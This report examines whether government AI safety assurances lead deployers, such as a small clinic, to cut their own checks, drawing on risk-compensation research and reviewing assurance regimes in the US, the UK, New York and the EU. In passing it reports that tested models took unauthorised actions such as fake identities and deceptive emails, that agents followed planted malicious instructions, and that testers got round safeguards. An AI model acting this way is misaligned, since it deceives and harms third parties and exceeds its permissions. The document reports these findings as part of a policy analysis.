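# Do government AI safety assurances lead deployers to relax their own checks?

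## Assurances, deployers and the ways that own checks can weaken

Several governments now test advanced AI models, set standards for them and announce safety agreements with the companies that build them. Officials do this mainly to find dangers and get developers to fix them. But an organisation that uses AI may learn that a government has tested a model, conclude that the model is fairly safe, and then check it less or give it riskier work. Nobody has yet measured directly how often this happens. The available evidence comes from related cases, such as car safety rules, child-resistant medicine bottles, fire tests on building products and security certificates among small firms.

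A clinic with six staff might buy a chatbot to answer patients' questions outside opening hours, such as how to book, whether to fast before a blood test, or what to do about a wound that has started bleeding again. The chatbot comes from a software vendor, which built it on a large language model from one of the big AI companies. The clinic's manager remembers a news story about a government institute testing that company's models. The manager has to decide how many evenings to spend testing the chatbot with awkward questions, whether a nurse should read the transcripts every week, and whether the chatbot may discuss medication at all.

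The news story could easily be true. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, tests leading models before release, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities that way. But the institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, so its access depends on goodwill and politics. The Trump administration reportedly asked American developers to keep unreleased models away from the institute, then dropped the request (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026, citing the Telegraph). So the manager can't tell from "the government tests these models" whether the government tested this one, or whether the testers looked for anything a clinic would care about.

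### Who checks what

The organisation that builds the model is the *developer*. The clinic is a *deployer*, an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or service. Article 3 of the EU AI Act similarly defines a deployer as a person or body using an AI system under its authority, except in personal, non-professional activity. The Act's term "provider" is broader than "developer". It covers anyone who develops a model or system and puts it on the market under their own name, so both the AI company and the chatbot vendor would count. A small deployer has few or no staff who can test the system, so it has to rely on others' judgement for most of what it believes about the system.

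*Own checks* are the steps a deployer itself takes to find or contain faults: testing before use, human review of the output, monitoring, and limits on what the system may do. The awkward questions the manager spent evenings asking are an own check, and so is a ban on medication advice.

The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) defines assurance, a term from accountancy, as measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of an AI system. A clinic's manager will never see the measurements, so for the clinic the communication is nearly all that matters. *Assurance* here therefore means any public statement, mark, test result or standard from which others infer that a product is safe to some degree. This includes a press release about a voluntary agreement, even if nobody measured anything. The UK guidance sets a higher goal, which it calls justified trust. It warns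 that there will never be a "silver bullet" and that organisations need to combine techniques suited to the setting in which they use the system.

That last point is about *scope*, meaning the hazards, model version and uses that an assurance covers. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), whose title refers to a common accuracy score for classifiers, draws on modern safety engineering to argue that one can evaluate safety only in the context of use. If so, no test of the model alone, however good, can settle whether the clinic's chatbot is safe. The *residual risk* is whatever risk remains after both the official checks and the deployer's own.

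### How a deployer may respond to good news

Suppose the institute found faults that would have hurt the clinic, and the developer fixed them. Some of the clinic's planned tests would then look for faults that no longer exist, so it would make sense to cut those tests. This is *justified updating*, and because it can happen, showing that people relax does not by itself prove complacency. Viscusi and Cavallo (1994), in *The Effect of Product Safety Regulation on Safety Precautions*, gave 200 people cigarette lighters with a child-resistant feature. The feature led people to think the lighters were safer, but there was no clear evidence that they overestimated how safe the lighters were.

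The *lulling effect* occurs when people overrate a protection and reduce their care by more than the real gain in safety warrants. The economist Kip Viscusi introduced the term in *The Lulling Effect* (1984) for parents' response to child-resistant aspirin bottles. His *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation* (1985) adds that people can also become less careful with products the safety measure doesn't cover. The clinic, for example, might trust an untested transcription tool because the chatbot came with a good reputation. Klebelsberg's model of objective and subjective safety describes the same problem in traffic psychology. *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006) explains that, in this model, safety declines when people's sense of safety rises proportionally more than their actual safety.

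Justified updating and lulling differ in whether the deployer's belief is right. In either case, the deployer may change how much it checks the system or how it uses it. The economist Philip Trammell draws this distinction in *Notes on risk compensation*, an essay about outsiders who do safety work on an AI company's behalf. The company may respond by doing less safety work itself, which is *crowding out*, or it may keep its safety work as it was and build or release something more dangerous. Trammell uses "risk compensation" only for the second response, but road-safety researchers also apply it to taking less care. The wider sense suits deployers better, because a clinic can easily do both. It can stop reading its chatbot's transcripts (crowding out) and let the chatbot discuss medication (*bolder use*). Lawyers and economists who write about accidents make a similar distinction between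 care levels and activity levels. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), an article on insuring AI developers, illustrates care by how cautiously someone drives per mile and activity by how many miles they drive.

Governments partly want bolder use of AI, so it is awkward to treat it as a failure. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the UK government expects assurance to raise confidence in AI and so support adoption and economic growth. A clinic that replaces the answering machine on its night line with a reliable chatbot is doing what the policy intended. Bolder use becomes a problem when the assurance does not cover the new use.

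Deployers can also respond to an assurance without forming any belief about safety. If the clinic's insurer asks for proof that the chatbot runs on a certified model, the manager may file the certificate and move on. The certificate then serves as a *regulatory licence*, which satisfies a rule whether or not it carries information about the product. This can look like lulling from outside, but the remedy is different. A lulled manager who learns that the certificate is nearly uninformative should go back to reading transcripts, while a manager who only needed the paperwork has no reason to change anything. If the certificate also shields the clinic from blame, it begins to work like insurance, where (as Vrolix describes for motorists) cover against the cost of an accident weakens the reason to avoid one.

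Finally, news of government action can make people *more* careful. Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2022), in *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns*, ran a randomised online survey of more than a thousand US managers. Some read about a proposed general law on algorithms, others about their own industry's regulator, existing law such as negligence and civil rights, or a data privacy law. Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers’ choices?* reports that all four kinds of news raised the importance managers gave to AI safety and lowered the number of business processes in which they planned to use AI over the next year, from a sample average of about 3.4. This trade-off between safety and adoption was sharper in smaller firms. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of interviews and surveys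 with AI practitioners, similarly cites Australian practitioners whose awareness of the subject came partly from their government's ethics principles.

This is evidence against assuming that government involvement always makes people less careful, though it answers a slightly different question. The managers read about duties that might fall on their own firms, and were not told that an expert had already checked the product. Such an assurance would reduce a manager's worries where a duty adds to them, and a single announcement can easily contain both. The experiment also measured plans rather than conduct, and one of those plans could weaken firms' own checks. Managers moved money towards AI strategy partly by spending less on training their current employees to use AI, though those employees would have to notice when the system went wrong.

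### Hedlund's conditions

The most usable test for when to expect people to give back some of a safety gain comes from road safety. In a lecture to injury-prevention specialists published in 2000, James Hedlund described risk compensation theory as the claim that people "use up" extra safety through riskier actions. He proposed four conditions, and Vrolix sets out each with a rule of thumb. By these rules, people are unlikely to compensate for a measure they do not notice, or for one that has no physical or mental effect on them. They will not compensate if they have no motive to behave differently or if somebody tightly controls their behaviour.

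| Condition | The clinic's position |
|---|---|
| Visibility | The manager knows about the government test. |
| Effect | The manager feels safer because of it. |
| Motivation | Checks take up nurses' time, and a chatbot that does more saves more. |
| Control | No rule obliges the clinic to read transcripts or to keep the chatbot off medication. |

A public assurance is more visible than most safety improvements. If a developer fixes a fault quietly, no deployer will relax because of it. A public assurance is meant to be noticed, so it meets the visibility condition whenever it reaches its audience. A small organisation that is short of staff nearly always has the motivation to relax its checks. Effect and control will vary. Effect depends on whether the deployer finds the assurance reassuring at all, and control depends on whether a law, a contract or a professional body sets the checks regardless.

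A measure can meet all four conditions and still produce a trivial response. Vrolix also reports a factor from the Norwegian researcher Rune Elvik that helps a little in judging the size of the response: people are more likely to adapt to the removal of a hazard if they had adapted to the hazard itself. For example, drivers who slow down for a narrow road speed up when it is widened. Similarly, a clinic that had banned medication advice out of fear can lift the ban, while one that never worried or checked has very little to relax.

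### A worked model of one deployer

A small calculation shows how much depends on beliefs. Suppose the chatbot has a serious fault with probability *p*, and that the fault costs the clinic 1,000,000 dollars if it gets past the checks. Checks cost money. Every 20,000 dollars divides the share of faults missed by *e* (about 2.7), so a clinic that spends *x* dollars misses a share *m* = exp(−*x*/20,000). The clinic does not know *p*. It believes the probability is *q*, and chooses *x* to make its expected total cost as low as possible:

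*q* × *m* × 1,000,000 + *x*

By the clinic's estimate, one more dollar of checks lowers the expected loss by 50 × *q* × *m* dollars. The clinic spends until that reduction falls to one dollar, which gives *m* = 0.02/*q*. It therefore always checks until it *believes* the residual risk, *q* × *m*, is 2%. The true residual risk is *p* × *m*, or 2% multiplied by *p*/*q*.

| Situation | True *p* | Believed *q* | Spent on checks | Share missed | Residual risk | Clinic's true expected cost |
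|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assurance | 20% | 20% | $46,100 | 10% | 2% | $66,100 |
| Risk halved, rightly judged | 10% | 10% | $32,200 | 20% | 2% | $52,200 |
| Risk halved, unnoticed | 10% | 20% | $46,100 | 10% | 1% | $56,100 |
| Risk halved, believed quartered | 10% | 5% | $18,300 | 40% | 4% | $58,300 |
| Risk not reduced for this use, believed halved | 20% | 10% | $32,200 | 20% | 4% | $72,200 |

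If the clinic's beliefs are correct, it spends about 14,000 dollars less on checks and ends up exactly as exposed as before. The *offset*, the share of a safety gain that people lose by changing their behaviour, is then 100%, even though nobody has made a mistake. If the clinic never hears about the improvement, its risk halves.

When the clinic believes the risk has fallen to a quarter, residual risk doubles to 4%. But its expected cost is still lower than with no assurance, $58,300 against $66,100, because it saves so much on checks. A deployer that overestimates an assurance can therefore be better off than before, so it has little reason to discover its mistake. In the last row, the clinic is worse off. The test may have been genuine, but it covered hazards other than the ones a clinic faces, and the manager took it as evidence about all of them.

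The figure is exactly 100% only because the model assumes that each 20,000 dollars removes the same fraction of the remaining faults, however much the clinic has already spent. If early checks are instead easy and later ones hard, the share of faults missed might be 2,000/(2,000 + *x*). Residual risk then still starts at 2% when *p* is 20%, but halving *p* lowers it to 1.4%, because the clinic's reduced checking cancels about two fifths of the gain.

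The offset can also exceed 100% without any error. Suppose the only check available to a clinic is an outside tester who charges 15,000 dollars and catches nine faults in ten. At a 2% chance of a fault, the tester saves 18,000 dollars in expected losses, so the clinic hires one and residual risk is 0.2%. If the chance halves to 1%, the tester saves only 9,000 dollars, so the clinic sensibly cancels and residual risk rises to 1%. Small organisations often face all-or-nothing choices like this, so the example is less unusual than it looks.

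A tight budget, by contrast, limits how much a deployer relaxes its checks. A clinic that can afford only 10,000 dollars of checks spends the full amount whether *p* is 20% or 10%, because in both cases it would like to spend more. Its residual risk falls from about 12% to about 6%, so it gets the full benefit of the lower *p*. A clinic that does no checks cannot cut back either. How far assurances could crowd out small deployers' checks therefore depends heavily on how much those deployers check in the first place.

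### When safer means bolder

Unlike the clinic above, which could change only its spending on checks, the user in Trammell's model can change only how boldly it uses the system. Trammell writes about an AI company and a catastrophe, but points out that the same mathematics applies to anyone who deploys anything that might go badly wrong. *C* is how capable the system is or how widely the user deploys it, and *S* is how much safety work others have done. The chance that nothing goes wrong is exp(−*C*/*S*). The user gets *C* + *k* if nothing goes wrong and zero if there is an accident, where *k* measures how much better it is to go without the system than to suffer the accident.

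The user does best by choosing *C* = *S* − *k* when *S* is larger than *k*, and by not using the system otherwise. Suppose *k* is 1. At *S* = 1, the user doesn't use the system and there are no accidents. At *S* = 2, the user chooses *C* = 1, and the chance of an accident is 39%. If safety work doubles again to *S* = 4, the user chooses *C* = 3, and the chance rises to 53%. Each increase in safety work makes the user better off and accidents more likely. Trammell gives the everyday example of flying. If aeroplanes had stayed as dangerous as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and fewer planes would crash.

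Flying also shows the limits of the argument. Once planes were safe enough for wide use, further safety work greatly reduced the risk per flight, because passengers had little to gain from more reckless flying. In the model, this is a ceiling on *C*. If raising *C* above 3 brings no benefit, doubling *S* from 4 to 8 lowers the chance of an accident from 53% to 31%. Compensation is strong when fear keeps people far below the level of *C* they would otherwise choose, and weakens as they approach that level. Trammell thinks this is why the effect seems so much larger in stock-car racing, where slightly more speed can win the race, than in ordinary driving.

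The effect of an assurance therefore depends on what is limiting the deployer's use of AI. If the clinic restricts its chatbot to appointments solely because the manager fears bad medical advice, a reassuring headline could lead the clinic to use it for much more. A shop whose chatbot already does everything the shop wants has no reason to expand its use.

Trammell guesses that compensation can be more than full but is usually partial, partly because of such ceilings and partly because people take time to respond. Risk is lower during the delay, which also makes the effect hard to measure, since a study that ends early will miss it. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, a study of distance-keeping during the Covid-19 pandemic, also found a partial response. People stood closer to someone in a mask, but this cancelled at most part of the protection. The study distinguishes risk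 compensation from *risk homeostasis*, the much stronger theory that people adjust their behaviour until they feel as much risk as they did before. Deployers could compensate somewhat even if that theory is wrong.

In all these calculations, the decision-maker pays for the accident. Vrolix notes that drivers who take part of a safety gain as speed are not being irrational, but they share the road with pedestrians, and Sam Peltzman's 1975 study of American car safety rules reported a shift of harm from drivers to people on foot. The EU AI Act's *Recital 13* acknowledges that the use of an AI system may affect people other than the deployer. Suppose each fault that gets through does the clinic's patients 3,000,000 dollars of harm that the clinic never has to pay for. The patients' expected loss is 60,000 dollars with no assurance. It is still 60,000 when the risk halves and the clinic judges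 it correctly, so the clinic gets the entire benefit of the government's work. When the clinic overrates the assurance, the patients' expected loss rises to 120,000 dollars. A clinic that had to pay for the patients' harm as well as its own would also cut its checks after an assurance, but from 73,800 dollars instead of 46,100, and would hold residual risk at 0.5% before and after.

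## The government AI assurances that exist in 2026 and what they cover

Governments mostly test AI models for severe misuse, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, while a clinic's main concerns are wrong answers and leaked patient records. In the United States, the federal testing centre has also stopped publishing its results, so a clinic's manager may hear only that testing happens.

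### Federal testing in the United States

The main American programme began with President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It directs federal agencies to build a classified benchmark of how good AI models are at hacking, and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. A developer may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorise a licence or any other compulsory approval.

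The label "covered" means that a model is unusually capable of hacking, so it is closer to a warning than to a mark of quality. The 30 days also end when the trusted partners get the model, so the developer can still change it before public release. Yet the order tells officials to help operators of critical infrastructure "such as rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities" obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. A rural hospital could therefore receive, through a government programme, a model that the government had examined for its hacking ability, and could naturally take that as a general endorsement.

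Officials finished the detailed testing framework on 3 August but at that point had not disclosed the document, the testing metrics or a start date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). They presented it to the leading companies the next day and do not plan to publish it, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). The framework reportedly covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that nobody had clearly defined either condition. Officials reportedly asked for model versions as close to launch-ready as possible. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, appear to fall outside the framework.

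Outsiders have tried to get the document released. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy nonprofit, published a joint appeal to the president on 9 September, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Another nonprofit, the Protect Democracy Project, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration that month. The White House's cyber office later declined to produce key documents anyway, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. There are decent reasons to keep a hacking benchmark secret, since developers could train their models to beat it. But deployers who can't see even an outline of the framework can't tell whether it is relevant to their own use.

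The Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has become less open. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models with it (GigaLaw, *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*). By 10 June the administration had reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). In November, an Associated Press story found that the centre was still not reporting publicly and had no permanent head (ABC News, 2026, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*). Former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The centre, since renamed CAISSI, gets 10 million dollars a year, about an eighth of its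 British counterpart's budget. The story contrasts the centre's lack of public reporting with car crash tests, where government researchers share the data with the public.

The silence is a loss to deployers, because the centre's old reports sometimes contained information they needed. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. CAISI found that AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average twelve times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on. A small firm choosing an agent to read its email could have used that finding.

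### The September accord

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection. Each company should have controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. An internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses them again, and an independent board committee oversees the whole process. The accord names cyber, biological and chemical risks, as well as models that hack or enter other systems in unintended ways. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements.

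The deadlines were set in December. By the 31st, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A newspaper could therefore truthfully report in January that all six companies have outside safety auditors, even if no auditor has reached a conclusion. As of November, the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance. Proposals for a public body to accredit such auditors have not been adopted.

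The clinic would learn only a little even from a completed audit. The auditor assesses whether the company's controls work, but a company with excellent controls against biological weapons could still have a model that gives poor advice on fasting before a blood test. The accord also doesn't help the clinic choose between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, because all three signed it.

### How buyers may read the federal test

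*White House AI Tests Could Become a New Trust Signal for Banks* (2026), from the payments trade outlet PYMNTS, predicted that banks and other regulated companies could soon treat the voluntary federal test as "something closer to a seal of inspection". This is a forecast, made the day after officials finished the framework, not a finding about what any bank has done. PYMNTS cautioned that the unreleased metrics and disclosure rules would determine whether the programme helps customers manage risk or gives vendors another box to check. If bank supervisors accepted the test as proof of diligence, it would acquire a regulatory licence like the one credit ratings had in finance.

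Nolan reports that some in the open-source camp worry the framework will push customers towards closed models that look "government-approved". They have a commercial interest in saying so, but they also know their customers. Their worry is about which models people buy, though, and a bank could switch to a government-tested model without relaxing its own checks.

### New York's testing centre

In November 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul announced that New York would test AI systems itself, at a new research centre at Binghamton University. The centre will also train researchers, according to Slashdot's *New York Launches Nation's First State AI Testing Program* (2026), which relays a Politico story. CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026) reports that researchers will examine whether AI systems are secure, whether people can manipulate them,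 and whether they can produce dangerous results or compromise privacy. This remit is closer to a clinic's concerns than the federal one.

The New York governor's office calls the testing at the state's planned AI centre "independent", according to *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says* (Spangler, 2026). *纽约州州长霍楚尔推出全美首个州级AI测试项目* (新浪财经 [Sina Finance], 2026) reports that the centre will get 30 million dollars from Tom Secunda, a co-founder of Bloomberg, and 25 million from the state and its university system. It is due to open before New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January. The law requires AI companies to submit detailed safety plans, which the state hopes the centre's researchers will review. But the researchers will get only the information that companies must disclose by law, and models still in development will stay confidential. A deployer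 who hears "independently tested by New York" could easily assume that the testers had more access than this.

### The UK institute

Britain's AI Security Institute does not certify models. The government introduced it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and stated in the founding policy paper that it was not a regulator. Its evaluations would not aim to designate any particular system as "safe", because the available techniques might not be good enough to establish that. The manager of a small clinic is unlikely to come across this disclaimer in a policy paper.

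The institute's tests in July 2026 show why the disclaimer matters. Nolan reports that two models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during cybersecurity evaluations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The tests had no pass mark, and both models could afterwards be accurately described as tested by the British government.

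The testers gave the models internet access and switched off key safety filters. Testing without filters makes sense if the aim is to learn what a model could do for someone who bypasses them, but the tested version then differs from the one customers buy. A bad result may therefore overstate the danger of the product on sale. A good result doesn't show whether the product's filters work or whether they block harmless questions from patients.

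### The CE mark and the duties that stay with deployers

Of the authorities described here, only the EU has a law that will put a mark on AI products. This is the CE mark, which already appears on toys, lifts and medical devices. A manufacturer uses it to declare that a product meets EU rules. Under the AI Act, only *high-risk* systems will carry the mark. These include certain safety components of regulated products, and systems for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring and sorting emergency patients by urgency.

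Before selling such a system, the provider must do a *conformity assessment*, a check against the Act's requirements, including those on risk management, data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Article 43 lets the provider do this itself for most of the listed uses. For biometric systems, such as face recognition, the provider needs an outside assessor, called a notified body, unless it has followed recognised standards. AI in a regulated product goes through the assessment that the product's own rules require. If the provider substantially modifies the system, it must repeat the assessment.

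A notified body's certificate lasts at most five years for AI in regulated products and four for the listed uses (Article 44), and the body must tell the authorities about certificates it issues, refuses or withdraws (Article 45). Authorities can allow a system onto the market without a completed assessment for exceptional reasons, such as public security (Article 46). Otherwise the provider signs a declaration that it takes responsibility for compliance (Article 47) and affixes the CE mark (Article 48). If a notified body did the assessment, its number follows the mark, so a CE mark without a number on a recruitment tool will mean that the provider did its own assessment.

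Deployers of high-risk systems still have their own duties under Article 26. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, and make sure their input data suits the system's purpose. They must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities. These duties are a form of what Hedlund calls control, because the law requires the checks however reassured the deployer feels.

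None of this binds providers or deployers yet. The main high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments that year moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delay applies to both providers and deployers, so deployers are unlikely to see a compulsory mark before their own duties begin.

The clinic's appointment chatbot is not on the high-risk list, so it would carry no CE mark under the Act even in 2028, and Article 26 would not require anyone to read its transcripts. But if the clinic used the chatbot to sort emergency patients, Article 25 could make the clinic the provider, with all of a provider's duties, because the clinic would have given the system a high-risk purpose that the vendor did not intend. That would deter one of the more dangerous kinds of bolder use, but only if the six-person clinic knew about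 Article 25.

### How developers cite government tests

Because officials say so little, a deployer will often hear about a government test from the company that sells the model. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* cites developers' partnership with CAISI and their voluntary commitments to the White House as evidence that the building blocks of a safety framework already exist. Customers are more likely to see a launch post than a policy paper like this one, or perhaps a *system card*, the technical document that a developer publishes with a model.

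When Anthropic launched an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, it said that the American and British AI safety institutes had jointly tested the model before release, but it gave no results. The institutes published their report the following month, covering the model's biological, cyber and software-development abilities and the strength of its safeguards. The American testers, who called their findings preliminary, had got round the built-in safeguards in most cases using publicly available tricks.

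System cards tend to be more precise. Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 said the institutes had focused on catastrophic risks from weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour. A careful reader of the card, which is more than a hundred pages long, could infer that nobody in government had tested the model's medical advice.

### Severe misuse and everyday faults

Governments have good reason to test for severe misuse. A model that helps someone attack a power grid could hurt far more people than a clinic's chatbot could, and no clinic could detect that danger. The clinic faces more ordinary risks, such as its chatbot giving last year's opening hours, telling a diabetic patient to fast for too long, or revealing one patient's appointment to another. These faults depend on the clinic's documents, the vendor's instructions to the model and the records the chatbot can open, none of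 which the government tested.

Even the word "cyber" can mislead, because the federal benchmark measures how well a model can attack computers, while the clinic needs to know how easily an outsider could trick its chatbot into handing over patient records. A model that does poorly on the benchmark could still be easy to trick.

Some government testing does address risks that small firms face. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI's testers had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. Combined with another weakness, the flaws could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites. OpenAI fixed them within one business day, which benefited every small firm that used the product. The accord's concern with models that enter systems in unintended ways could help small firms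 similarly, as more of them give agents access to their email and accounts. Small firms are therefore justified in treating government assurances as some evidence that a product is safer.

In the previous section's worked model, suppose that 19.5 percentage points of the clinic's 20% chance of a serious fault come from everyday problems and half a point comes from hazards that governments test. If testing removed those hazards entirely, the clinic should cut its spending on checks by about 500 dollars. A manager who thought the testing had halved the overall risk would cut it by about 13,900 dollars, and residual risk would rise from 2% to 3.9%. The split is invented, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it much. If the tested hazards made up 5 of the 20 points, the right cut would be about 5,800 dollars, and the same mistake would still raise residual risk to 3%.

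The table sets out what each assurance covers and what remains for the deployer to check.

| Assurance and issuer | Hazards | Version | What is public | Left to the deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal testing framework (White House and security agencies) | Advanced hacking ability; reportedly national security risks | Closed models, reportedly near launch-ready | The executive order, but not the framework or benchmark | Accuracy, privacy and fitness for the deployer's use |
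| CAISI evaluations (US Commerce Department) | Capabilities and security | Early versions, before public release | Older reports; publication has stopped | The same, plus finding out whether CAISI tested the model at all |
| White House accord (six companies and the president) | Cyber, biological and chemical risks; unintended access to systems | Controls on models in training and in use | The accord and its deadlines | Every fault outside those controls, including ordinary wrong answers |
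| New York's centre (state and Binghamton University) | Security, manipulation, dangerous results, privacy | Limited by what companies must disclose | Plans only; no test results yet | All checks for now |
| AI Security Institute tests (UK government) | Mainly severe misuse and loss of control | Often before release, sometimes without safety filters | Some findings, with no safety certificate | Deciding whether the product is safe enough for its purpose |
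| CE mark under the AI Act (usually the provider itself) | Risks to health, safety and rights in a declared high-risk use | The system as sold, with reassessment after substantial changes | The mark and, for deployers, instructions; compulsory from December 2027 or August 2028 | Oversight, suitable input data, monitoring and logs |

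## Seat belts and other car safety rules

Researchers have studied responses to government safety measures for longer in driving than in almost any other field. In the mid to late 1960s, the US government began requiring new cars to have seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, penetration-resistant windshields, dual brakes and padded instrument panels, according to the economics website Econlib. In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman concluded that drivers had offset the entire benefit by driving less carefully. Most later studies of ordinary drivers found a much smaller response, and the clearest exceptions come from motor racing.

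### Peltzman's forecast

Engineering studies at the time implied that annual road deaths would have been 20% higher without the required devices. That estimate assumes that people drive the same way with or without the devices. Peltzman thought drivers trade safety against "driving intensity", which *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) describes as speeding, following closely, taking risks at intersections and so on. A seat belt lowers the injury a driver can expect from each extra mile an hour, so drivers may choose to go faster. The theory doesn't predict how much faster. Winston and colleagues point out that a driver could keep the whole gain in safety, use it all up by driving faster, or even end up less safe than before.

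Peltzman therefore had to estimate how many people would have died without the rules. He fitted an equation linking the death rate to economic and other conditions in earlier years, then used it to forecast deaths in the years after the rules began. The forecast was close to the actual number of deaths. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes the conclusion he put forward "most confidently", that the rules had not affected the highway death rate.

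But Peltzman's figures suggested that the rules had changed who died, saving some people inside cars while causing more pedestrian deaths. They also suggested an increase in non-fatal crashes. Cafe Hayek (2006), an economics blog, lists cyclists among those harmed as well. This is what one would expect if better-protected drivers took more risks, since seat belts don't protect pedestrians. Peltzman was more cautious about this explanation than about the total number of deaths. According to a summary of his monograph *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), the evidence was "broadly consistent" with some increase in risk-taking.

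The estimated offset depends heavily on the forecast of how many people would have died without the rules. Suppose 50,000 people die in a year with the rules in force, and engineers estimate that 60,000 would have died without them. A forecast of 50,000 deaths without the rules implies that they saved no one, an offset of 100%. But if the true figure was 55,000, the rules saved 5,000 of the expected 10,000 people, and the offset was only 50%. A forecast that is 9% too low therefore doubles the estimated offset.

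*Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* reconstructed the equations behind Peltzman's forecast and found them too unstable to be useful for prediction. It also argued that he had chosen some variables arbitrarily, left out important factors, and drawn conclusions about young drivers that did not match their actual accidents.

Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, objected to how Peltzman grouped deaths. Motorcyclists, for example, were counted among the people killed outside cars, so a rise in motorcycling could look like careless car drivers killing more people around them. Robertson accounted for cars and motorcycles separately, dropped some misleading proxies, and found with the same model that regulation had reduced deaths and that pedestrian deaths had not changed. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting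 Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated the model with richer data and found little or no offset. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offset, but the engineering benefits appeared to far outweigh it.

Peltzman now defends the idea more than the study. In an interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he calls the study "a primitive piece of work" and says he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in today to redo it. He adds that his critics accept the basic theory and argue only about the size of the response. That understates his disagreement with Robertson and Garbacz, who found almost no response.

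### Seat-belt laws, state by state

The 1960s rules required cars to have seat belts but did not require anyone to wear them. New York was the first state to require belt use, in December 1984, and every other state except New Hampshire followed over about the next eleven years. Because the laws started at different times, researchers could compare states with one another instead of relying on a national forecast.

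*The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) uses data on deaths from all 50 states and the District of Columbia for 1983 to 1997, and counts deaths inside and outside cars separately. Belts protect people in cars, but they can affect pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists only by changing how drivers behave. So if belts make drivers reckless, deaths outside cars should rise as more people buckle up.

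Each extra percentage point of belt use saved about 136 lives a year nationally and had no statistically significant effect on deaths outside cars. A simple comparison between states had shown more deaths both inside and outside cars where more people wore belts. Cohen and Einav think that this is because people buckle up where driving is dangerous, and that some earlier researchers mistook this pattern for risk compensation.

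A finding of "no significant effect" does not rule out some offset. In one version of Cohen and Einav's model, the best estimate is about one extra death outside cars for every seven lives saved inside. The margin of error runs from slightly fewer deaths outside cars to about two extra for every five lives saved. Another version of the model points weakly towards fewer deaths outside cars. In some of Cohen and Einav's calculations, deaths outside cars rose by about 9% after states passed laws that let police stop drivers just for not wearing a belt, a result they could not explain.

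Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reassessed this work with data up to 2019, and their results fit poorly with strong risk compensation. Laws that let police stop drivers for not wearing a belt reduced deaths in cars by 5 to 9%, and most estimates for people outside cars showed no effect. The exceptions came mainly from estimates that gave more populous states more weight. Three of those four estimates showed more deaths outside cars after a state moved to stricter enforcement, so risk compensation may still offset a modest part of the benefit.

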